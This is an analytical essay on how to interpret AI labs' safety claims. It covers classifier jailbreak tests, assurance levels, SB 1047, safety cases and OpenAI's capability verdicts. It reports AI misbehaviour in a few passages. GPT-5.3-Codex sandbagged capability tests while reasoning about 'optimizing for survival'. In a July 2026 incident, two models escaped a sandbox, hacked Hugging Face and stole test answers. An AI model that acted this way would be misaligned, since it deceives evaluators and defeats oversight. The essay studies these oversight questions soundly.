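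The baseline in the pledge is slightly unclear. "Initial" could mean the prototype that Anthropic invited outsiders to attack, or the classifiers it first deployed in May 2025. The policy links to the announcement of the May 2025 protections, which supports the second reading.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, which might serve as a baseline. Anthropic could run its current classifiers against the same attacks. But it has had time to train them on those attacks, so a good score would not show how the classifiers handle new ones.

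Tests with human attackers avoid this problem. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the test of the prototype, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), also from Anthropic, describes one of a successor.

| | Prototype | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | Over 1,700 hours |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| What counted as a universal jailbreak | Detailed answers to all ten | Answers to all eight, as detailed as an undefended model's |
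| Universal jailbreaks found | 0 | 0 |

The absence of universal jailbreaks in both tests does not show that the systems are equally robust. If attackers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, the rule of three gives a 95 percent upper bound on that rate of about one per 1,000 hours for the prototype and one per 570 hours for the successor. The successor's rate could be far lower than the prototype's, or almost twice the prototype's upper bound. The tests also used different questions and definitions of success, so the bounds are not strictly comparable.

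Robustness could also be measured by the number of days on which the public can easily find a highly effective universal jailbreak. Before 2026, Anthropic expected this to be at most one day in every five to ten, or 37 to 73 days a year. In February 2026, it knew of no such jailbreak since May 2025. This measure is close to the harm Anthropic wants to prevent, but it depends on how quickly jailbreaks are fixed and whether attackers keep them private, as well as on the classifiers.

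### What would settle it

An official would first have to ask Anthropic which attackers the comparison assumes. It could mean that the new classifiers must resist today's attackers at least as well as the initial ones would if Anthropic still used them. That requirement gets easier to meet every year, because attackers keep finding ways past old defences. It could also mean that the new classifiers must be as hard for today's attackers to beat as the initial ones were for the attackers of 2025, which gets more difficult as attackers improve. Anthropic writes in the policy that it "cannot make guarantees" about attackers who continually adapt. This caveat is attached to its broader expectation of meeting the industry-wide standard, not directly to the pledge, but it makes the easier reading more likely.

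On that reading, a direct experiment could settle whether Anthropic had kept its word. Anthropic would protect the same model with either the initial or the current set of classifiers, randomly assign skilled attackers to one set or the other, and give both groups the same questions and number of hours. If the attackers found 20 universal jailbreaks against the initial set and 10 against the current one, this would be good evidence that Anthropic had kept its word, because equally robust sets would produce a split at least that favourable to the current one only about 5 percent of the time. If they found 2 against the initial set and 1 against the current one, this would be almost no evidence, because equally robust sets would produce a split at least that favourable half the time.

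So the experiment needs dozens of successful attacks, which are expensive to obtain against strong safeguards. Anthropic already does part of this work, since it generally runs a dedicated bug bounty before it deploys a significant change to its classifiers. It would also have to test the initial set of classifiers each time. If it compared each version only with the previous one and accepted a 5 percent loss each time, ten changes could leave the classifiers 40 percent less robust than at the start.

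A comparison of two filters' robustness would also have to use the same questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* shows how hard it is to separate dangerous research from ordinary research with the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. A lab may therefore have good reasons to let more questions through, but nobody needs a jailbreak for a question that the filter allows. If Anthropic tested only the questions it still blocked, a narrower filter could look more robust while letting through more dangerous information.

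The promise of "equally or more robust measures" also covers more than the classifiers. In May 2025 Anthropic used more powerful classifiers to check conversations for jailbreaks afterwards. By February 2026 it had lowered the priority of this monitoring because it had not found the results useful enough to act on. An official can't judge whether the remaining measures are as robust as the original set without knowing how much the monitoring had contributed.

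Finally, the classifiers have to be running. From May 2025 to April 2026, they did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access, often poorly.

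Anthropic later searched the conversations with one of its models, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The Next Web reports that Anthropic nonetheless raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and concluded that similar gaps were more likely to exist elsewhere.

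The gap closed before version 3.4 took effect, so it did not break that version of the pledge. But testing the classifiers could not have revealed the gap, because they might have been just as robust on the traffic they did screen. An official checking the pledge would also need to know what share of all traffic the classifiers cover, with traffic from users whom Anthropic deliberately exempts counted in the total. A single life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions.

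## What “assurance” and “high assurance” claim

An official who wants to know whether a lab's classifiers run on all of its traffic can take the lab's word for it or have someone check, and people call both "assurance." An executive who gives a senator "my assurance" is making a promise. A witness who speaks "with assurance" feels certain, perhaps without good reason. To engineers and auditors, assurance means evidence that justifies believing a claim. A lab that reports "high assurance" that its model won't help anyone build a weapon could mean any of the three.

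### What "high" measures in older fields

Auditors, security evaluators and safety engineers all work with grades, but the grades measure different things.

Auditors offer two levels of assurance, and the wording of their conclusion shows which one they are giving. For reasonable assurance, which auditing standards describe as high but not absolute, they gather enough evidence to state an opinion directly, such as that a company's accounts are fairly presented. For limited assurance, they do much less work, mostly asking questions and comparing figures, and conclude only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest the accounts are wrong.

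The level of assurance describes how strong the auditor's evidence is, whether or not the conclusion is favorable. An auditor can be reasonably sure that a company's accounts are false. Similarly, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a lab's safeguards are very poor.

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems and smart cards, has seven assurance levels. Evaluators test a product's functions against its documentation at the lowest level, and also check formal, mathematical descriptions of its design at the highest. But the product's maker usually chooses which security functions and threats the evaluation covers. Microsoft's Windows 2000 reached level 4 in 2002 against requirements that assumed well-managed systems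 and users who weren't hostile. A product evaluated at level 2 against determined attackers might be safer to connect to the internet. Evaluators attack products with more skill at the higher levels, so a higher level is some evidence of protection, but only against the threats the evaluation covers.

Safety engineers use safety integrity levels for equipment such as a system that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, explain that engineers first assess the risk, then use it to set the level the equipment must reach. A "high" level describes an outcome, which is how rarely the equipment fails when needed. Under the main international standard, IEC 61508, a system that acts only occasionally may fail on at most one demand in ten at level 1 and one in 10,000 at level 4.

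Engineers cannot confirm the strictest targets by testing alone. For equipment that runs continuously, level 4 allows less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 300 million hours without a failure, or some 34,000 years with one machine, to show this with 95 percent confidence. They therefore also require stricter design methods at higher levels, and have to trust that those methods achieve the target.

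| Grade | What a higher grade measures | Can a poor system get a high grade? |
|---|---|---|
| Limited or reasonable assurance (auditing) | Evidence behind the auditor's conclusion | Yes, because the conclusion can be unfavourable |
| Common Criteria levels 1 to 7 | How thoroughly evaluators examined the stated functions | Yes, if the maker claimed little |
| Safety integrity levels 1 to 4 | How rarely the system may fail | Only if it misses its target unnoticed |

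Feakins and colleagues suggest that the labs' own levels, such as Google DeepMind's critical capability levels, may be a counterpart to safety integrity levels. The comparison is loose because the labs' levels define which abilities call for safeguards but don't set a failure rate that the safeguards must meet. An official who used to regulate chemical plants could still read "high assurance" as a promise of few failures, while one who used to buy secure software could read it as a report of thorough checking.

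### "Reasonable assurance" in SB 1047

California's legislators fought over the word "assurance" in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

Early drafts of SB 1047 let a developer avoid most of the bill's duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability (Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*). On 5 June, Wiener changed this standard to "provide reasonable assurance". The new draft added that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty" (California Legislature, *California Senate Bill SB1047*, 2024), which is close to what auditors mean by the term.

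Later that month legislators removed the exemption. The bill now required every developer it covered to write a safety protocol giving reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model with an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling critical harm. The standard therefore allowed some doubt and some risk.

Opponents described a much stricter requirement. A coalition of organisations wrote that the bill would make developers "guarantee that their models cannot be misused" (*CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter*, 2024, copy from the International Center for Law & Economics). An open letter, *Blenders versus bombs*, objected that no AI builder could ensure that nobody would use its model to do great damage. CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's news service, reported that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that developers cannot predict every possible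 use of a model. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists "prove", "guarantee" and "certify" among the words that critics used. Researchers at Caltech called the task "virtually impossible" when the bill already disclaimed certainty.

These critics treated assurance as a promise. A developer that promises nobody will misuse its model breaks that promise as soon as somebody does. But if assurance means justified grounds for confidence, a developer that tested its model well did provide assurance, even if its conclusion turned out to be wrong.

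The same confusion affected the argument about perjury. Company officers had to certify compliance under oath, so some critics warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Brookings replied that perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, and quoted Wiener: "Incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury."

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a better argument in a letter to Wiener. It accepted that perjury requires knowledge, but predicted that lawyers would tell officers to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less informative. If so, raising the penalty for a false statement strengthens the commitment behind it but reduces what readers can learn from it.

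### How far the wording caused the change

In August Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Calvin explained the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Calvin's reasons were that models can behave unexpectedly, nobody can foresee every harm, and courts already use "reasonable care" to decide who is liable for an accident.

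A lab can take reasonable care without having grounds to assure anyone that its model is safe. For example, it might run every test that a careful developer would run and get inconclusive results. Brookings thought the change from assurance to reasonable care meant "likely less rigor in safety and more certainty in the legal environment". The final text of *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) still forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The bill therefore required much the same outcome as before, but it now required good conduct from developers instead of evidence.

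Brookings judged that the misreading "likely played a role" in removing the standard. Calvin's explanation supports this, since the point about unforeseeable harms answers the critics' main complaint. The misreading was partly understandable, because "reasonably exclude the possibility" does sound like a demand for near-certainty, and the coalition wrote its letter in the month that Wiener dropped the phrase. Even the bill's supporters sometimes overstated what it required. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) defended the bill's requirements as "not onerous", yet described a developer as "responsible for guaranteeing the safety" of versions of its model that other people had retrained up to a certain limit, which the committee doubted was possible.

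But several objections would have held even if everyone had understood the word. The Chamber of Commerce complained that developers had to judge a model's abilities before training it, when there was nothing to test. The committee agreed, and this was one reason it abolished the exemption. The Chamber was wrong to conclude that nobody could train a frontier model, because a developer without the exemption could still train one under the heavier duties. The AI Alliance pointed out in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that the exemption also depended on what outside experts could make the model do by retraining it, which could be almost anything.

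House Science Committee Democrats wrote that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations needed to carry out the bill were "significantly underdeveloped". This is a serious objection to "reasonable assurance" in its correct sense. Financial auditors can give reasonable assurance because their profession has settled, over decades, how much evidence is enough. In 2024 nobody had settled that for frontier models, so the bill used the auditors' phrase without the standards needed to apply it.

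The timing also suggests that the wording was only one of many causes. The same amendments removed the penalty of perjury, scrapped a planned regulator and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. Brookings considered the last change, which Anthropic had requested, the most significant. It may also have mattered more than the change of standard, because a requirement for evidence before release is weaker if the state can't fine a developer until harm has happened or is about to.

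Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, six weeks after "reasonable assurance" was removed from it. He objected mainly that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, without considering whether people used them in risky settings, so the misreading probably helped to remove the phrase but had little to do with the veto. The bill's disclaimer did little to correct the misreading, perhaps because readers of a two-page letter never saw it, and perhaps because "guarantee" suited the letter's purpose. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, according to the committee's later analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), and Wiener introduced SB 53.

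### Confidence in a safety case

Labs and researchers have no auditor's standards to rely on, so they have borrowed the safety case from engineering. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Barrett and colleagues, defines confidence in a case as the degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that its argument adequately supports its main claim.

A lab could put a probability inside its claim or grade the argument from outside. In principle, it could also follow a standard that already links engineering methods to levels of risk, as carmakers do with ISO 26262. Frontier AI has no such standard, so the lab has to decide for itself how much work is enough.

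Grading an argument from outside is difficult. Barrett and colleagues tried having language models, instead of a panel of experts, estimate how likely each part of an argument is to fail. Other people can repeat this procedure more easily than an expert's guess, but the models may make the same mistake each time. The researchers found that trying to produce numbers improved the safety case even when the numbers weren't credible.

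They also suggest that the confidence needed in each part of an argument depends on how the argument is structured. Their seven-part example needed 99.3 percent confidence in each part because every part had to hold. If a lab instead had two independent arguments for one claim, either of which would be enough, 90 percent confidence in each would leave only a 1 percent chance that both failed.

Their method, Assurance 2.0, also has a stricter idea of confidence that isn't a percentage. A case deserves "indefeasible" confidence when no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. A case with even one serious unanswered objection fails this standard, however high the lab's estimate.

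### Google DeepMind's argument about scheming

Google DeepMind published a safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims that its developer didn't intend. The company argued that a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the best humans and have at least a basic awareness of its own situation. It then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked these abilities.

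*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports the findings of six outside reviewers who each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months. They found that the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model does not reliably show stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed. The tests gave only weak support to the claim the safety case needs, which is that the model lacks the stealth that would matter in real use. The results for situational awareness followed the same pattern.

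The reviewers reached these grades by asking how much more likely the test results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. The difference can be small, because a capable model might also fail the tests, either by hiding its ability or because it had worse tools than it would have in real use. To use invented figures, if an incapable model failed 95 percent of the time and a capable one 60 percent, a failure would multiply the odds that the model is incapable by only about 1.6. The reviewers gave no figures of their own in the main text because the estimates would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped.

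They also attacked the premise that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind had reasoned that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause such harm. Two software failures, however, caused large losses without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

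The CrowdStrike case is a better counterexample than Knight Capital, whose loss falls below the reviewers' threshold for "severe harm". Google DeepMind had not defined the term in the safety case, so the reviewers set the threshold themselves at $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. Both cases were accidents, so they show that one accepted change can do great damage, but not how often someone could do it on purpose.

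Other gaps made the claim hard to assess. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google's about 185,000 employees. It also had no stated expiry, although Google DeepMind is likely to keep improving its models' situational awareness because it makes them more useful.

The company didn't say how confident it was in the case. The reviewers didn't give a confidence figure either, because they thought one would mean little while serious doubts about the logic remained.

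"Weak support" describes the strength of the evidence, and Gemini 2.5 Pro may well have been harmless. The reviewers had also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the authors' bias. They judged the case as if it were meant to justify a release, though they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it that way or only as research. They praised the company for making an unusually explicit argument, which also gave them much more to criticise.

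### Is it still a safety case?

Feakins and colleagues think the problem begins earlier, with what labs and AI researchers took from engineering. Safety cases became part of British nuclear regulation in 1965. In industries like this, engineers start a case when they start the design and revise it until they retire the system. Researchers on frontier AI mostly write about cases that a lab would assemble after building a model, to justify releasing it. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout their development, and that tests in which nothing crashes are only part of the evidence.

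They argue that researchers recommend safety cases for AI because the method has a track record in dangerous industries, but that this record is no reason to trust an AI version that leaves out the techniques used there. An official who hears "safety case" and thinks of a nuclear plant may then trust the document more than it deserves. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

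This criticism is persuasive about the borrowed reputation but less decisive about the cases themselves, because a lab could test a finished model well enough to justify releasing it even if it kept poor records of how it built the model. Feakins and colleagues also concede that many of engineering's quantitative methods may not work on systems as unpredictable as frontier models. They give an example argument to illustrate their alternative, but don't test whether the alternative leads to better decisions.

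A sound case may also fail to inform the person who acts on it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that staff can now use AI to write a coherent safety case or system card that nobody at the lab fully understands. They propose that decision-makers sign a statement of what they understand, list what they don't, and show that they can explain the case, use it to make predictions, and challenge it. They devised tests of these abilities for a fictional robotics company but have not yet given them to anyone. Such tests would help to distinguish how certain an executive feels from the grounds for that certainty.

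### Four levels for auditing AI companies

Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to check labs' claims and propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much readers can rely on an audit's results.

| Level | What the auditors get | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually a few weeks with one system, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
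| 2, moderate | Months, with internal records and staff interviews | Problems in systems they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years, with full access to models and authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks, including of hardware, and unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

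The wording of the conclusions changes with the level, as it does in financial auditing. At level 1, auditors might conclude that in three weeks they "found no evidence" that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At level 2, they can state that they reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. Level 4 is meant to convince even a rival government, for example if the United States and China agreed on safety standards and each suspected the other of cheating.

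For almost a year, Anthropic's classifiers did not run on traffic from contractors' platforms. The chance of an audit finding this gap would have depended on its level. Auditors at level 1 would probably have tested the public product and found its classifiers working. At level 2, they would have found the gap only if they had sampled those platforms. At level 3, they would have had a good chance of finding it, because everything the company does is in scope.

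A level sets how hard auditors look, and the result could be good or bad at any level. Readers may forget this if most published audits are favourable, which could happen because Brundage and colleagues expect companies to fix many problems before the auditors publish. "Level 3" could then come to sound like a mark of safety, as a high Common Criteria level sometimes does. A favourable result can also go out of date within days or weeks if the company changes a filter or adds a tool, so Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true.

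They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they judged level 3 very difficult at best, and thought it might become possible in early 2027 if large investments began soon. By their scale, no auditor could give "high assurance" about a frontier lab at that time. A lab that used the phrase in a system card that month might have had good evidence, but it was grading that evidence itself. An official would have had to ask what scale the lab used.

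## “Ruled out”, “cannot rule out” and “treated as High”

Labs publish scales for their models' abilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical, and a model that reaches either one needs stronger safeguards. After testing a model, a lab usually says that it has ruled a level out, that it cannot rule the level out, or that it will treat the model as having reached it. Only "ruled out" is a claim about what the model can do, although all three can sound like measurements.

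### Three verdicts in one system card

OpenAI used all three phrases in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* when it released that coding model in February 2026. The company ruled out High for AI self-improvement, a level it defines as matching a capable mid-career research engineer. It treated the model as High in biology and chemistry, as it had other models in the GPT-5 series. In cybersecurity, it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached High but could not rule this out, so it treated the model as High there too.

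| Verdict | Outcome | Evidence | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ruled out" | The model lacks the dangerous ability | Strong enough to exclude the ability | The lab will do without that level's safeguards |
| "Cannot rule out" | No claim | Too weak to exclude the ability | None by itself |
| "Treated as High" | No claim | No claim | The lab will apply that level's safeguards |

The burden of proof differs too. Suppose a lab's tests suggest a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A lab that adds safeguards unless it can rule the ability out will add them, because it has to prove that the model is harmless. If the lab instead waits for definitive evidence of the ability, it won't add them, and its critics have to prove that the model is dangerous. A lab that treats the model as High can act before anyone has proved that the model is dangerous or harmless.

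### Ruling a level out

"Ruled out" needs the most evidence, because the lab will skip safeguards based on that finding. For self-improvement, OpenAI relied on two sets of tests. In the first, the model tried to reproduce changes engineers had made to a large internal codebase, and hidden tests checked the result. In the second, it tried to diagnose 20 problems that had each taken a team at OpenAI more than a day to solve. GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the first set and slightly worse on the second.

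These results are good evidence that the new model was no better at research than the old one. They support "ruled out" only if the old model was clearly below the level. OpenAI does not say in its discussion of the results what score would have changed its verdict. With 20 problems, each one is worth 5 percentage points.

A model can also fail a test on purpose. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions testing its abilities in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases the model reasoned explicitly about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. OpenAI's practice of counting refusals as successes doesn't catch a model that deliberately answers incorrectly. Apollo didn't report this behaviour on the research tests, so the finding weakens but doesn't overturn the verdict on self-improvement.

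### An alarm or a formality

OpenAI based its cybersecurity verdict on three tests that it uses as "canaries", or early warnings. Its staff studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills, which were finding advanced weaknesses, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. OpenAI chose one test for each skill. It considers a model below High if it falls short on any of the tests, but a model that does well on all three may still be below High.

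GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It matched its predecessor on professional hacking puzzles and succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated attacks on whole networks, up from 8. OpenAI had kept the predecessor below High because it was not consistent enough, but the score on the benchmark OpenAI uses to measure consistency, which covers known weaknesses in web applications, rose only from 87 to 90 percent. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference was about three attempts in 102, which chance could easily produce.

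However, the model solved none of the multi-stage attacks that Irregular, a security company testing it for OpenAI, gave it under realistic constraints. OpenAI also noted that its simulated networks had no active defenders. The evidence was therefore mixed, and "cannot rule out" described it fairly.

How much "cannot rule out" should worry an official depends on how many harmless models would get the same label. Suppose an official initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that 95 percent of models with the ability would pass the lab's warning tests. If 30 percent of models without the ability would also pass, a pass raises the chance to 44 percent. If 90 percent of them would pass, it rises only to 21 percent. The lab would write "cannot rule out" in both cases, though only the first result gives the official much more reason to worry.

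The phrase can also become a formality through repetition. OpenAI treated every model in the GPT-5 series as High in biology, so readers learned little about GPT-5.3-Codex from seeing it treated the same way. Its biology results were also mixed. It scored below the median expert at fixing errors in published laboratory protocols and above the median expert on virology problems. An official who wanted to know whether the danger had grown would have had to compare scores across models, because an increase short of Critical would not have changed the classification.

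Treating a model as High means applying safeguards, but it does not establish how well they work. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the safeguards included training the model to refuse harmful requests, an automated monitor that reads conversations, and identity checks for people who often use its riskier hacking abilities. Testers spent 1,375 hours attacking the part of the monitor that decides what to block and found six complete universal jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute found one in about ten hours. It worked on roughly 78 percent of a set of requests that OpenAI supplied, with up to 200 tries per request. OpenAI decided that these results did not have to delay the release, because the monitor was only one layer of protection and the company expected to catch many attackers by other means.

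### Verdicts at Anthropic and Google

Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of its critical capability levels. Like "ruled out", this gives an outcome without grading the evidence behind it. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming showed that such a grade can matter a great deal.

Anthropic has indicated how confident it is in some of its negative verdicts. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the November 2026 system card for Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider the model to have met the company's threshold for automated research, "though this assessment is uncertain". An official can learn more from this than from a bare "not reached", but still can't tell whether "uncertain" means a 10 percent or a 40 percent chance of being wrong.

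Anthropic's policy also handles growing doubt differently from OpenAI's High label. Anthropic recommends that every frontier lab make a "strong argument" that its models won't cause a catastrophe by sabotaging the lab's work. While the risk is "merely plausible", the argument can be simple and rest mainly on what the model is unable to do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the lab would probably have to add monitoring, restrictions on the model's access, and evidence that the model isn't inclined to deceive. The burden of proof is always on the lab, but the policy doesn't specify how much doubt makes the simple argument inadequate.

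### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-5.3-Codex as the company's first model to hit the High category for cybersecurity. This description makes the High classification, which was a precaution, sound like a measured result. Within days of the release, a dispute began over what the precaution obliged OpenAI to do.

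The Preparedness Framework calls for protection against hackers, and a High rating in cybersecurity can also require safeguards against the model itself, in case it deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards and had therefore broken SB 53, which makes a lab's published framework binding.

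OpenAI disputed that reading of the framework. It had written in the system card that it "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any High cyber model used inside the company needed the extra safeguards. It had meant to require them only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated such autonomy and OpenAI was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws".

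Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A lab may write almost any plan and change it later, as long as it follows the plan and doesn't lie about it.

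The choice of reading matters because OpenAI conceded much of the factual point. It had been monitoring its staff's use of its models for five months, but it reviewed their activity only afterwards, which it wrote would not adequately protect against the risks of using a dangerous model internally. OpenAI's own account suggests that it didn't have the extra safeguards that the framework may have required for every High cyber model.

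Even on its own reading, OpenAI applied different burdens of proof in the two halves of its argument. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out, but it omitted the extra safeguards because the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy. Yet OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests of such autonomy and relied on substitutes and the judgement of its own experts. If it had applied its cybersecurity rule to autonomy, it would have needed to rule autonomy out, which it could hardly have done with such weak tests. The Midas Project made a similar objection, pointing out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

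Some of the evidence in the system card also supports the critics. OpenAI described the model's performance on simulated networks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed the model still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. Together, these observations make "did not demonstrate" less reassuring than it first appears. But neither proves that the model could have carried out a long sabotage campaign unaided, and its failure on Irregular's multi-stage attacks suggests that it had clear limits.

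OpenAI could defend the difference, because a lab may reasonably demand more evidence of an unlikely danger before guarding against it. Hackers would start attacking a public model's safeguards at once, while harm from the model's own motives was more speculative, and OpenAI's monitoring suggested that the model had a low tendency to misbehave. An official would still need the framework to state which burden of proof applies to each safeguard, because "High" alone doesn't show this.

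SB 53 also has requirements for publishing changes to a framework, so OpenAI's compliance could depend on whether its note explained an existing rule or replaced it with a weaker one. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

### After the July hack

The question came up again in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a locked-down test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The models were the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. They exploited a "zero-day", a security flaw that nobody had reported, to reach the internet, then stole the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that the models worked independently for days.

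Johnston argued that the excuse from February no longer applied, because a model that could do this "clearly has long-range autonomy", and asked where the safeguards were. The hack suggests that OpenAI's own reading of the framework would require the extra safeguards for GPT-5.6, which the company was already treating as High. It doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier, because the models involved were newer.

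Some experts thought the models had gone further and reached Critical. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. A Critical rating would therefore have restricted OpenAI far more than "treated as High", which let it keep selling the model.

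Johnston thought that a plain reading of the framework put the models at Critical, but that this could be disputed. The definition refers to zero-day exploits "of all severity levels", and the flaws the models used may not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. A hack of one company is also limited evidence about "many" systems. The hack could more easily satisfy the other half of the definition, provided the attack was new and Hugging Face was well defended.

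OpenAI didn't answer when asked whether the models had reached Critical. It said it was conducting a review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. It could have said that it couldn't rule out Critical, as it had for High in February, but applying the same caution to Critical would have raised the question of whether to stop development. California's view that the hack was not a reportable incident doesn't settle whether OpenAI had followed its framework.

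### A threshold that expectation can meet

Anthropic's threshold for automated research concerns AI that speeds up the development of better AI. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic's models would meet the threshold if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which means within a factor of five. The threshold would also be met if Anthropic were to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the usual rate, as long as the doubling is plausibly due in large part to automated research and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

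The usual rate is also hard to beat. Progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the best run of at least three model generations it has observed without such help. In Anthropic's example, the usual rate makes training nine times as effective in a year, through more computing power and better methods together. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, which would make training 81 times as effective (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity might achieve much less than that.

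The burden of proof is light by comparison. Anthropic doesn't have to observe the doubling, and it only needs to find AI's role in it "plausible". This lighter burden suits an early warning, because a company that waits for test results learns about an acceleration only after it has built the faster models. It also makes the verdict harder to check, since outsiders can examine past results more easily than a company's expectations.

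### "Less than 2" and "about 2"

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's claims about this threshold several times. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to fully automate it. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that much of the evidence was not public.

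The public version of Anthropic's August risk report acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 in a private version that METR read. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

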